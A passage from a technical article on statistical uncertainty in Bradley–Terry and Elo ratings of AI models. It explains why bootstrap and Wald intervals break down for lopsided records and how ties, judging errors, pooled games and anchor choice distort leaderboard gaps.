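| 1,000–10 | 692 to 908 | 702 to 920 |

The two methods nearly agree when there are ten upsets, but their upper limits differ by 157 points when there is only one. Plomecka and colleagues allow each chess pair 40 games. At a 99% win rate, those games give Fisher information of only about 0.4, so a Wald interval based on them alone would be unreliable.

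## Confidence intervals from resampling and simulation

Many AI leaderboards compute their intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates how much the ratings would vary by refitting the model to resampled copies of the results:

1. Draw as many comparisons as the original data contain, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit all the strengths to this new list.
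3. Repeat the first two steps hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the refitted gaps as the ends of the 95% interval.

The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error, and its intervals can be longer on one side than on the other. In the checkers ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, the interval for the lowest-rated model, Grok 4.3, extends 149 points below its rating and 99 above. But resampling can only reuse results that occurred, so it works badly when there are few or no upsets.

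### What resampling does to a one-sided record

If A beat B 20–0, every resampled copy is also 20–0. All the refits give the same gap, and the interval has no width.

Suppose model A beat model B 19–1. A bootstrap resample of those 20 games leaves out B's only win with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, and the estimated rating gap in that resample is infinite. Because this happens in more than 2.5% of resamples, the upper limit of the 95% percentile interval is also infinite, unless the fit includes a penalty. With a penalty, the upper limit is the gap that the penalized fit gives for a 20–0 record.

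| Penalty | Bootstrap interval for 19–1 (Elo points) | Bootstrap interval for 20–0 (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-normal prior on each strength | 256 to 460 | 460 to 460 |
| Jeffreys | 280 to 645 | 645 to 645 |
| Squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 300 to 1,014 | 1,014 to 1,014 |
| Imaginary win of $10^{-8}$ per side | 301 to 3,720 | 3,720 to 3,720 |

A bootstrap interval of "460 to 460" could easily mislead a reader into thinking the gap is known exactly. After a sweep, the interval is a single value set by the penalty, so it misses the true gap unless that value happens to be exactly right. Sweeps of 20 games are common when the true win rate is 95% or more.

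A bootstrapped rating is therefore not necessarily reliable. In *SynthRL*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) used bootstrapped Bradley–Terry ratings to sort illustrated maths questions into easy, medium and hard. An AI judge picked the harder of two questions, with 128 comparisons per question. They call the resulting scores "statistically robust". But if the judge had picked one question as harder in all 128 of its comparisons, that question would also win every comparison in every resampled copy, so resampling would add no information about how much harder it was.

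For an isolated pair, a short calculation gives the number of upsets needed for a finite upper limit. If a record has $u$ upsets in $n$ games, the probability that a copy contains none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{u}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-u}.$$

The upper limit is finite only if this probability is below 2.5%, which requires $u > \ln 40 \approx 3.7$. The match must therefore include at least four upsets, regardless of its length.

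| Record | Copies with no upset | Bootstrap interval without a penalty (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 100% | Infinite at both ends |
| 19–1 | 35.8% | 301 to infinity |
| 18–2 | 12.2% | 191 to infinity |
| 17–3 | 3.9% | 147 to infinity |
| 16–4 | 1.2% | 70 to 511 |

The bootstrap's lower limits are also too high when there are few upsets. For a 19–1 record, the bootstrap interval starts at 301 points, the profile-likelihood interval at 238, and the exact interval at 192.

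In a larger pool, games against other opponents add some variation. In the earlier example, A beats B 20–0, A beats C 15–5 and C beats B 15–5. If the analyst resamples each pair's games separately, the standard error of the gap between A and B is 91 points to a first approximation, compared with 107 from the information formula. The fitted model predicts about one upset in the 20 games between A and B, but resampling never produces one, so those games contribute nothing to the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty.

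### Refits that fail

The fitting program can also fail on resampled copies of the data that contain no upsets. The analyst then has to decide how to handle the missing ratings, and that decision can determine where the interval ends.

Plomecka and colleagues discard any of their 500 resamples that do not converge. This is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the results. But if the resamples that fail are the ones without upsets, discarding them removes the largest gaps. For an isolated 19–1 record, the remaining resamples give an interval of 301 to 511 points. The upper end equals the estimate itself, so the interval excludes any larger gap.

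The analyst can also give a model with a missing rating the lowest rating in the pool. This is roughly right for a weak model that lost every game in the copy, though it can still understate how far behind the model is. It is badly wrong for a strong new model that is missing because the copy included none of its few games. A penalty avoids both problems, but the penalty then determines the upper limit, as in the first table. With any method, a report should give the number of failed refits, because a failure rate above 2.5% can change a 95% interval completely.

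### Resampling within pairs, simulation and posterior draws

The ordinary bootstrap draws from one list of all games, so the number of games between two models varies from one resampled dataset to the next. In some of these datasets, a model with few games may have none linking it to the rest of the pool. Resampling within pairs prevents this by keeping each pair's number of games fixed. Plomecka and colleagues also resample the two seating orders separately, because moving first can be an advantage. When they ignored seating order, the average interval on their combined leaderboard widened from 13.8 to 14.6 points.

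Resampling within pairs assumes that the games of a pair are independent and equally informative. It does not use the Bradley–Terry model to determine how much the results should vary, which is an advantage if the model fits badly. However, because it draws only from the observed games, a pair in which one side won every game has the same one-sided record in every resample.

A parametric bootstrap simulates new results from the fitted model. It draws each pair's number of wins from a binomial distribution with the fitted win probability, then refits all the strengths. In the example with model C, A's fitted probability of beating B is 94.5%, so about two thirds of the simulated matches between them include at least one win for B, although B won none in the real match. The accuracy of the interval depends on how well the Bradley–Terry model describes the results.

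For an isolated pair, simulating from the unpenalised fit is identical to resampling. A 20–0 record has a fitted win probability of 1, so every simulated record is also 20–0. Simulating from a penalised fit produces some upsets. With unit-normal priors, the interval runs from 210 to 460 points, and the estimate is at its upper end because no simulated record can be better than 20–0.

Posterior sampling keeps the actual results instead of generating new ones. It draws many possible sets of strengths, in proportion to how well each explains the results and how plausible it was under the prior. A 95% posterior interval contains the middle 95% of these draws. Even for a sweep, the interval has a finite width if the prior assigns a total probability of 1 to the possible gaps.

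| Method | 95% interval for 20–0 (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| Resampling, unit-normal penalty | 460 to 460 |
| Simulation from the unit-normal fit | 210 to 460 |
| Posterior, unit-normal prior | 250 to 785 |
| Posterior, Jeffreys prior | 352 to 1,846 |
| Exact, no prior | At least 277 |

The lower limits of the two posterior intervals differ by about 100 points and the upper limits by more than 1,000, because only the prior rules out very large rating gaps. Posterior draws are still the best choice in this group for a model that never loses, provided the report states the prior and shows the interval under at least one other prior. The interval describes what a person who accepted that prior should believe, and it is not guaranteed to have 95% coverage.

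### How CodeClash tested its intervals

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of bootstrap with the standard errors from the information matrix. In its benchmark, AI models write and improve programs that compete in six games, including poker, tank combat and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated memory. Each pair of the eight models played ten tournaments in each game, 1,680 in total.

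One study resampled whole tournaments 1,000 times and separately simulated 1,000 sets of results from the fitted model. The uncertainties from both methods agreed well with the information-based standard errors, which were 16 to 20 points for the combined ratings.

| Agreement with the original ranking | Resampling | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models in the same order | 98.3% | 97.8% |
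| Same model in first place | 89.6% | 83.9% |

These results are only weak evidence about one-sided records, because the combined ratings are not very spread out. The top model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is 437 points above the bottom one, Qwen3 Coder. That gap implies a win rate of about 92.5%, or four to five upsets in the 60 tournaments between them. The methods should agree with each other when there are that many upsets, and most pairs should have more.

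Results in single arenas are more lopsided. The Core War ratings span 715 points, which implies that the top model beats the bottom one 98.4% of the time. With ten tournaments per pair, the top model would win all ten against the bottom one about 85% of the time. The 98% agreement applies to the combined ranking, so it does not show that resampling works for records this one-sided.

### When 20 wins are worth fewer

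Each CodeClash tournament has 15 rounds, but Yang and colleagues count it as one result. The models keep editing the same program from round to round, so one early mistake can affect many rounds. OpenAI's o3 won 65% of all rounds but only 26% of those that followed a loss. Part of the drop arises because rounds that follow a loss are more often against strong opponents, but independent rounds would be unlikely to produce such a large difference. Resampling the rounds separately would make the ratings look too precise.

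The same problem arises when several games use the same prompt, random seed or opening, or when a model plays nearly the same game each time. If $n$ results come in groups of $m$, and any two results in a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, every game counts in full. With $\rho = 1$, each group counts as a single game.

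Suppose A won all 20 games, four from each of five openings. The next table applies the exact method using the effective number of games in place of the actual number. This is only an approximation, but it shows how quickly the evidence weakens as that number falls.

| Correlation within an opening | Effective record | Lower limit for the gap (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20–0 | 277 |
| 0.5 | 8–0 | 93 |
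| 1 | 5–0 | −15 |

In the last row, the data do not even establish at the 95% level that A is stronger. A sweep also gives no information about $\rho$, because when results never vary, there is no way to tell whether they vary together. The analyst has to estimate $\rho$ from other pairs that used the same openings and had closer results, or compare the game records to see how often the models repeated their moves.

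When enough results vary, the bootstrap can account for dependence between games by resampling whole groups, such as all games from one opening. The method needs many groups, and with only five openings the intervals would be unreliable.

Resampling whole groups matters in Lit2Test, a benchmark of research proposals. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 200 sets of research papers and asked for one testable research idea from each set. An AI judge then compared every pair of ideas within each set, 1,200 pairs in all. The comparisons are dependent because each idea takes part in three of them, and a bad idea might lose all three.

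When Wang and colleagues resampled the 200 sets of papers instead of the 1,200 pairs, the confidence intervals became 11% to 27% wider because pairs from the same set are not independent. This is equivalent to having about 62% to 81% as many independent comparisons. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples under either method.

Grouping can also narrow an interval. Plomecka and colleagues have models replay the same random setup with the seats swapped, so luck that helps a model in one game tends to help its opponent in the other. Resampling these games in pairs made the intervals 10% narrower in poker and 12% narrower in a bargaining game, which implies a correlation of about −0.2 in the formula above. Across all ten games, resampling in pairs left the average interval on the combined leaderboard at 13.8 points. Counting each team game four times, as the scheduling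 program does, misleadingly narrowed it to 12.7.

### Choices that resampling leaves untouched

Lit2Test also shows that a decision about which results to keep can matter more than sampling error. The judge saw each pair of ideas in both orders and picked the same winner both times in 950 of the 1,200 pairs. In the other 250, the winner changed or the judge declared at least one tie. Wang and colleagues set these aside as unresolved, which makes the remaining records more one-sided. GPT-5.2, for example, beat DeepSeek-V3.2 180–4, with 16 pairs unresolved.

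The published strengths are described as a fit to the 950 stable pairs, but they match each model's total wins, as a maximum-likelihood fit must, only if each unresolved pair counts as half a win for both sides. GPT-5.2 is about 441 Elo points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 in the published strengths, and about 641 points ahead when the model is refitted to the stable pairs alone. This 200-point difference is several times the width of the published intervals for individual strengths (43 to 47 points). Resampling cannot reveal it, because every resampled dataset treats the unresolved pairs in the same way.

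Wang and colleagues also decided in advance that if one model won essentially every stable comparison against another, they would report the order of the models and treat the size of the gap as a diagnostic only. This rule is sensible, and the effect of the unresolved pairs suggests applying it to records such as 180–4 as well.

The choice of judge is a further source of error, and resampling one judge's verdicts does not measure it. In Lit2Test, a second AI judge agreed with the first on 86.1% of the stable comparisons and produced the same ranking. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) rated writing models with a single AI evaluator, and describes its resampling intervals as "conditional" and its main ranking as dependent on that evaluator. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

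### Calibrating intervals on held-out models

Kargi and Salinas try to measure the judge's error directly. They use AI verdicts to estimate ratings for 55 models that already have ratings from human votes, then compare each estimate with the human rating. They use these errors to build an interval for a new model's rating, a method called split conformal prediction.

For each model $i$ with a known human rating, they calculate

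$$S_i = \frac{|\text{AI-derived rating}_i - \text{human rating}_i|}{\text{bootstrap standard error}_i}.$$

The new model's interval is its AI-derived rating plus or minus $\hat q$ times its own bootstrap standard error. With $n$ known models and a target coverage of 90%, $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest value of $S_i$, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up. To test the method, Kargi and Salinas leave out one model at a time and use the other 54, so $\hat q$ is the 50th smallest value. If the bootstrap standard error is 10 points and $\hat q$ is 4, the interval extends 40 points in each direction.

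The number of known models limits the confidence level a finite interval can have. For 99% coverage, the rule would use the 55th smallest of 54 values, which does not exist, so the interval would have to be infinite. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 known models.

When each AI verdict counted as a full win or loss, the conformal intervals had close to 90% coverage, but their median width was 132 to 261 points, depending on the judge. The judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low. The correlation between this error and the human rating ranged from 0.49 to 0.90 across eight judges. Ordinary bootstrap intervals do not account for this error because it is present in every resampled copy of the data. The conformal intervals were much narrower at similar coverage when the win probabilities described earlier replaced full wins and losses.

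Testing the intervals on held-out models can show whether they usually contain the human rating, but with 55 models the check is rough. If the true coverage were 90%, the observed coverage would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The guarantee also holds only on average across models, so the intervals could miss the human rating more often for the strongest models than for average ones.

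The guarantee also assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the known ones, as if picked at random from the same population. A model stronger than all 55 is not typical of that population. The judges' errors grew with model strength when verdicts counted as full wins, so such a model's error could easily exceed those used to set $\hat q$.

A perfect result on held-out models would validate only predictions of the human leaderboard. Kargi and Salinas say that their target is the fitted human rating, not an underlying skill. If a model won every human vote, its human rating would depend on the penalty in the fit, and an accurate prediction would reproduce the effect of that penalty. The conformal interval would also fail if the new model won every AI-judged comparison. The bootstrap standard error of its rating could then be close to zero, and multiplying it by $\hat q$ would still give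 an interval with almost no width.

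## When one strength per model does not describe the results

The intervals described so far account for luck but assume that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. This assumption matters more when results are one-sided, because the widest gaps on a leaderboard come mostly from adding up smaller ones, which relies on the formula. One-sided results also make the assumption harder to check. Win rates of 98% and 99% are 122 Elo points apart, and a test needs about 980 games to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the 5% level. Between closely matched models, 122 points is the difference between win rates of 50% and 67%, and the same test needs only about 66 games.

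### Crashes and judging errors

Some losses have nothing to do with strength. The program that runs the game may crash, a model may run out of time or return an illegal move, or a judge may name the wrong winner. Suppose such errors reverse a share $r$ of all results. The formula then becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = r + (1-2r)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_i-\theta_j))}.$$

With $r = 2\%$, a model that should win every game is recorded as winning 98% of them, which is odds of 49 to 1. The rating gap estimated from direct games between two models therefore cannot exceed 676 points in the long run.

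| True gap (Elo points) | Gap that direct games show with 2% of results reversed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 190 |
| 400 | 368 |
| 800 | 607 |
| 1,200 | 668 |
| 1,600 | 675 |

Without errors, two models 1,600 points apart would show that gap whether they played each other directly or were compared through a chain of four 400-point steps. With errors, direct play gives 675 points, while the chain gives 368 per step, or 1,472 in total, so the fitted gap depends on which pairs the organiser schedules.

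An analyst can include the error rate $r$ in the formula when fitting the ratings. An upset between models with very different ratings then counts as a probable error and barely affects the ratings. At a gap of 1,600 points and an error rate of 2%, one upset has about 0.5% of the downward pull on the estimate that it has in the ordinary fit.

Allowing for errors makes the gap more uncertain. For a 19–1 record, the estimate rises from 511 points with no errors to 597 with a 2% error rate. At 5% it is infinite, because one error is expected in 20 results, which accounts for the only loss. With no errors, the profile-likelihood interval for this record has an upper limit of 1,013 points, and an error rate of just 0.3% removes that limit. All these error rates fit the record equally well, so the analyst has to estimate $r$ from other data, such as crash logs, repeated judgements of the same answers,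 or upsets between models that are very far apart.

Careless voting has a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a preference dataset with random ones, two models moved by up to five ranks (reported in Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Half of the random votes are right by chance, so this amounts to an error rate of about 5%, which limits directly measured gaps to 511 points.

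Crashes and illegal moves, unlike judging errors, are failures of a particular model. If the stronger model forfeits 2% of its games this way, its win rate cannot exceed 98% against any opponent. Whether to count these losses depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. They are real failures of the system as someone would use it, but poor evidence of how well the model plays chess. If the cause of each loss is recorded, the analyst can fit the ratings with and without forfeits.

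A model's rating can depend substantially on the software around it. Plomecka and colleagues re-evaluated eight models after updating the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to a model and reads back its move. On the combined leaderboard, which spans 346 points, all eight ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points, while the ratings of 15 unchanged models moved by −27 to +19 points.

### A clear order without additive gaps

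The Bradley–Terry model can fail even with perfect records, because it assumes that gaps in strength add up, which is a much stronger condition than the models having a consistent order. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, distinguish two weaker conditions. Under weak stochastic transitivity, the competitors can be ranked so that the higher-ranked one wins at least half of the games in every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires a higher-ranked competitor to do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Any set of win rates that follows the Bradley–Terry formula meets both conditions, but win rates can meet both without following the formula.

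The example has five players, numbered from strongest to weakest. The table gives the true probability that the row player beats the column player.

| | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Player 2 | | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Player 3 | | | 60% | 99% |
| Player 4 | | | | 51% |

These win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so the order is not in doubt. But suppose only four pairs ever meet, equally often: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5. With unlimited games, the fit gives these ratings in Elo points, with player 5 fixed at zero:

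| Player | Fitted rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 952 |
| 3 | 798 |
| 2 | 154 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 |

Player 3 is rated 644 points above player 2, although player 2 would win 60% of their games. The error comes from adding rating gaps. Player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time, and player 4 is almost level with player 5, so the formula puts player 3 far above player 4. Player 2 beats player 4 only 70% of the time, so the formula also puts player 3 far above player 2. Player 3 would beat player 4 only 60% of the time, but the ratings don't reflect this because the two never play each other.

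Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 games and bootstrapped them 100 times. The 5th to 95th percentile range was 726 to 813 points for player 3 and 125 to 203 for player 2. Because these ranges don't overlap, an analyst would be very confident in ranking player 3 above player 2, which is the wrong order.

The analyst could not have detected the problem from the data. Five players have four gaps in strength to estimate, and only four pairs met, so the fit reproduces all four win rates exactly. The data can reveal a poor fit only if more than four pairs have met.

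A round robin corrects the order in this example. Tang and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally likely to meet and the number of games grows without limit, the fitted strengths rank competitors by their average win rate, which gives the true order under strong stochastic transitivity. Refitting the example as a round robin puts player 2 about 65 points above player 3, close to the 70 points their direct games imply. The sizes of the gaps can still be badly off. Player 3 is only about 320 points above player 5, while its 99% win rate against player 5 implies 798.

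Under weak stochastic transitivity, a Bradley–Terry fit can give the wrong order even with a full round robin. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A should rank first because it beats both opponents more often than not, but the fit ranks B first because B has the higher average win rate, 74% to A's 51%. On a leaderboard with many weak models, this favours a model that reliably beats the weak ones over a model that narrowly beats every other model.

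### Cycles

Sometimes the results have no consistent order. If A beats B 19–1, B beats C 19–1 and C beats A 19–1, the Bradley–Terry fit makes all three equally strong. Each estimated gap is zero with a standard error of about 63 points, so the interval excludes any lead above about 124 points, even though one model in each pair wins 95% of the time.

A richer model can describe such results by giving each competitor two lists of numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, in place of one strength:

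$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = u_i \cdot v_j - u_j \cdot v_i.$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign, as it should, but the gaps no longer have to add up. Tang and colleagues credit versions of this model to several earlier papers, including a 2023 paper in which Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel argue that real-world games are transitive but not additive. Bertrand and colleagues found that their version improved predictions on held-out data, but Tang and colleagues object that the data were tables of win rates between every pair of players, which are much more complete than ordinary match records.

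Tang and colleagues tested whether real results follow the Bradley–Terry formula by randomly splitting each dataset in half. They fitted ratings to one half, then added the two players' ratings as extra predictors when fitting the other half. If the formula holds, these predictors should not improve the fit, but they improved it by more than chance would explain for chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the board game renju.

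This test found no significant departure from the formula for Chatbot Arena or the card game Hearthstone. Tang and colleagues then switched to predictors based on the two-list model and rejected the formula for both. Trying another test after the first finds nothing makes a false alarm more likely, so the result for Chatbot Arena is less convincing than the one for chess.

The departure also hardly matters for predicting an average Chatbot Arena vote. Tang and colleagues predicted each vote from the votes before it and scored the forecasts with the negative logarithm described earlier. Ratings with one strength per model, updated after each vote, scored 0.6607, and the two-list model scored slightly worse, at 0.6611. But a score of about 0.66 is typical of contests with a 63% favourite, so this comparison is weak evidence about pairs in which one model wins 99% of the time.

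A model with one strength per competitor often predicts better than a richer model, even when it is wrong, because it has far fewer numbers to estimate. In the datasets that Tang and colleagues studied, this was typical below about 1,000 games per competitor. The chess data of Plomecka and colleagues have 8,838 games for 39 models, or about 227 per model, so replacing the single strength would probably make their predictions worse. For a leaderboard of this size, it is more practical to keep one strength per model and look for pairs that it describes badly.

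### Pooling different games

Leaderboards often combine results from several tasks, which shrinks the rating gaps between models. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time in one game and 40% of the time in another. The gaps are 798 and −70 points, which average 364. If a single fit uses the same number of results from each game, A wins 69.5% of them and the pooled gap is only 143 points.

The fit averages win rates, which barely change when an already large lead grows. If A improved until it won 99.9% of its matches in the first game, its lead there would grow by about 400 points, but the pooled gap would grow by less than 4.

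The combined leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues, which gives each of ten games the same total weight, shows the effect. Ratings span 1,648 points in chess and an average of 872 points across the ten games, but the combined ratings span 346. Gemini 4 Carbon is at the top of the combined leaderboard and GPT-6 Luna is at the bottom, and both have ratings in nine of the games.

| Game | Gemini 4 Carbon's lead (Elo points) | Implied win rate |
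|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,198 | 99.9% |
| Lines of Action | 1,077 | 99.8% |
| Four in a Row | 874 | 99.3% |
| Checkers | 742 | 98.6% |
| Word Association | 614 | 97.2% |
| Dark Hex | 417 | 91.7% |
| Coin Game | 329 | 86.9% |
| Bargaining | 175 | 73.3% |
| Dots and Boxes | −96 | 36.6% |
| Average | 592 | 87.0% |

An average win rate of 87.0% corresponds to a gap of 331 points, close to the published 346, so averaging win rates explains nearly all of the difference between 592 and 346. The rest of the contrast with chess arises because a model's lead varies from game to game. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes.

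The pooled gap is a reasonable measure of how often the first model would win if someone picked a game at random, but it does not measure the typical lead within a game. Across all models and games, Plomecka and colleagues report an average gap of 235 points within a game and 92 on the combined scale. They attribute the drop in the top models' ratings, described earlier, to this mismatch.

The order of the models is less sensitive to how the games are combined. When Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, including averaging the ranks, between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. The same problem can arise on a leaderboard with only one kind of task. If a model wins nearly every difficult maths question and half of the casual chats, its overall rating depends on how many of each users submit.

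### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties, so leaderboards usually count a tie as half a win for each side. Plomecka and colleagues do this in every fit. Huang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena gets the same estimates by counting each decisive vote twice and each tie as one win and one loss. Doubling the counts would make standard errors from the information formula about 29% too small compared with half-wins, but it does not affect bootstrap intervals that resample whole votes.

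With half-wins, a tie acts as half an upset. If A wins 18 games against B and ties two, the record becomes 19–1 and the gap is 511 points, even though B has never won. Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970 that gives ties their own probability. For a gap $\Delta$,

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}.$$

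The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Two equal models tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, and $\nu = 0$ gives the ordinary formula.

| Share of ties between equal models | Gap from 18 wins, 2 ties and no losses (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| 0% (ties as half-wins) | 511 |
| 15% ($\nu = 0.35$) | 634 |
| 33% ($\nu = 1$) | 826 |

If ties are common in a game, two ties are weak evidence that B can compete with A. The analyst has to estimate Davidson's tie parameter $\nu$ from the whole pool, because A never lost to B and the estimated gap from this pair alone would be infinite.

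A rating gap also has a different meaning in Davidson's model. It gives the odds of a win against a loss, ignoring ties, so a 400-point gap means ten wins for every loss. Gaps from the two methods are therefore not comparable when ties are frequent.

When ties count as half-wins, the information formula also overstates the standard error. In the bargaining game, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 eight times, lost twice and tied 12 times. The formula treats this as a 14–8 record and gives a standard error of 77 points for that pair alone. The robust standard error is 49 points, because scores vary less when many games are tied. Bootstrap intervals also reflect this smaller spread. A scheduler that relies on the information formula would request more games than it needs.

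### When a ranking depends on two votes

A single result can have a large effect on a fitted gap. Huang and colleagues developed a way to search for the few votes that matter most to a ranking:

1. Fit the model to all votes and note which models are in the top $k$.
2. Take one model from inside the top $k$ and one from outside, starting with the closest pair.
3. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote, using a linear approximation that needs no refitting.
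4. Remove the votes that most support the current order, up to a chosen share of the data.
5. Refit the model exactly and see whether the two have changed places. If not, try the next pair.

The exact refit ensures that every change the method reports is real, but the method can miss some changes because the approximation may select the wrong votes.

In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes (0.003%) changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five. On a web development leaderboard, 18 of 10,501 votes had to be removed to change the top model.

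In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions made it more robust. However, they also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between the models, so a benchmark with a wider gap between its top two will look more robust even if its votes are no better. The search also deliberately picks the votes whose removal most affects the ranking, so its result is not the probability that the ranking is wrong. For two nearly tied models, an ordinary confidence interval would have shown that the order was uncertain.

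Which two votes these were is more informative for one-sided records. In the linear approximation, a vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the result and its predicted probability. That difference is 0.95 when a 95% favourite loses and 0.05 when it wins. A strong model's rating can therefore depend heavily on a few losses to very weak opponents, which are also the results most likely to be errors.

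With only one or two upsets, the approximation is inaccurate. For an 18–2 record, it predicts that removing one loss will widen the gap by 87 points, but the gap actually widens by 120. For a 19–1 record, it predicts an increase of 174 points, but the gap actually becomes infinite. Removing one of A's 19 wins instead would narrow the gap by only 9 points.

Someone should therefore read the transcript of any upset that largely determines a gap. If A's one loss in 20 games was caused by a crash, and the claim concerns playing strength, the record becomes 19–0. The exact interval then starts at 268 points, up from 192, and has no upper limit. The exclusion rule has to apply to wins as well, because checking only surprising losses would remove errors that hurt strong models and keep those that helped them. Preferably, the organiser sets the rule before seeing the results.

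### Checking the fit

The most direct check compares predicted and observed upsets at different rating gaps. The analyst fits ratings to part of the data, groups the remaining games by the fitted gap between the two models, and counts the upsets in each group. Using separate games matters because a maximum-likelihood fit always matches each model's total wins in the data used to fit it. The next table shows what a 2% error rate would look like if the ratings were accurate.

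| Gap (Elo points) | Upsets predicted in 1,000 games | Upsets expected with 2% of results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91 | 107 |
| 800 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 21 |

The difference is clearest at the widest gaps, where a modest number of games is enough to detect it. In 150 games at a gap of 1,200 points, the chance of at least one upset is 96% with these errors and 14% without them. These games can be spread across many pairs. In the chess ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, 30 pairs are at least 1,200 points apart, and 27 of them have met. Five or six games from each would provide about 150. A scheduler that stops games between distant models saves money but removes most of the evidence for this check.

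Another check is to remove the games between distant models and refit. If the formula holds, the remaining games should give about the same gaps. If errors reverse 2% of results, two models 800 points apart would appear 607 points apart in direct games and 736 points apart when compared through an opponent rated halfway between them, so removing the direct games would widen the fitted gap. The analyst should use ratings from separate games to choose which pairs to remove, because otherwise the choice depends partly on luck in the games being refitted. The remaining results must also satisfy Ford's condition, or some of the new gaps will be infinite.

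Refitting cannot help when the results form a single chain, as in the five-player example, so the organiser has to add games between two players who have not met. The fitted ratings predict that player 3 will win 19 or 20 of 20 games against player 2, but player 3 would actually win 8 on average, so one short match would expose the error. Direct games between models next to each other in the ranking are especially useful because they test the order as well as the formula.

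Much lower-rated models may win more often than the ratings predict because the higher-rated model sometimes crashes, or because the results combine a game it nearly always wins with one it often loses. Splitting the results by game and by the recorded reason for each loss is usually enough to distinguish these causes.

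## From strengths to ranks and statistical groups

Most leaderboards show one confidence interval beside each rating. Readers usually want to compare two models or know a model's rank, but these intervals are a poor guide to either.

### How the anchor changes the intervals

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* gives an example from a March 2020 survey in which members of a university department made 750 choices between pairs of online activities from a list of 21. "Virtual Meeting" appeared in only 8 comparisons, but the software used it as the anchor because it came first in the data. Its rating was therefore fixed and had no uncertainty, while every other activity had a very wide interval. When the average rating was fixed at zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and the other intervals became much narrower.

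Fixing the average rating gives the smallest total variance. If the analyst fixes model $r$ instead, the total over $d$ models rises by $d$ times the variance of $r$'s rating relative to the average. This increase may be large when a leaderboard anchors on its weakest model, because the rating of a model with few wins is hard to estimate precisely.

Suppose A beats B 70–30, B beats a much weaker model C 19–1, and A and C never meet. The table gives Wald intervals in Elo points.

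| | C fixed at 0 | Average fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A's rating | 302 to 1,016 | 142 to 395 |
| B's rating | 162 to 861 | 2 to 240 |
| C's rating | 0 to 0 | −624 to −156 |
| Gap between A and B | 73 to 221 | 73 to 221 |

A is clearly stronger than B, even though their intervals overlap under both anchors. With C fixed at zero, an error in the gap between B and C moves A and B up or down together, so it cancels out of the gap between A and B. The variance of that gap is the sum of the two ratings' variances minus twice their covariance. On the log-odds scale, the variances are 1.100 for A and 1.053 for B, and the covariance is 1.053. The gap therefore has a variance of 0.048, which gives a standard error of 38 points.

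If B had beaten C 20–0 and C's rating were fixed at zero, the ratings of A and B would have no upper limit, but the interval for the gap between A and B would stay the same.

Overlap between confidence intervals is misleading even when the errors are independent. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 2.77 times its standard error, but 1.96 times is enough for significance at the 5% level.

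### Publishing errors that readers can compare

A leaderboard of 39 models has 741 gaps, too many for a printed table. David Firth and Renée de Menezes proposed a shorter summary in 2004, called quasi-variances. Each model gets one number $q_i$, chosen so that

$$q_i+q_j\approx\text{Var}(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)$$

for every pair. The software finds these numbers by minimising a penalty for the mismatch, added up over all pairs, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes software for fitting such models, points out that the square root of $q_i$, the quasi standard error, stays the same whichever model is the anchor.

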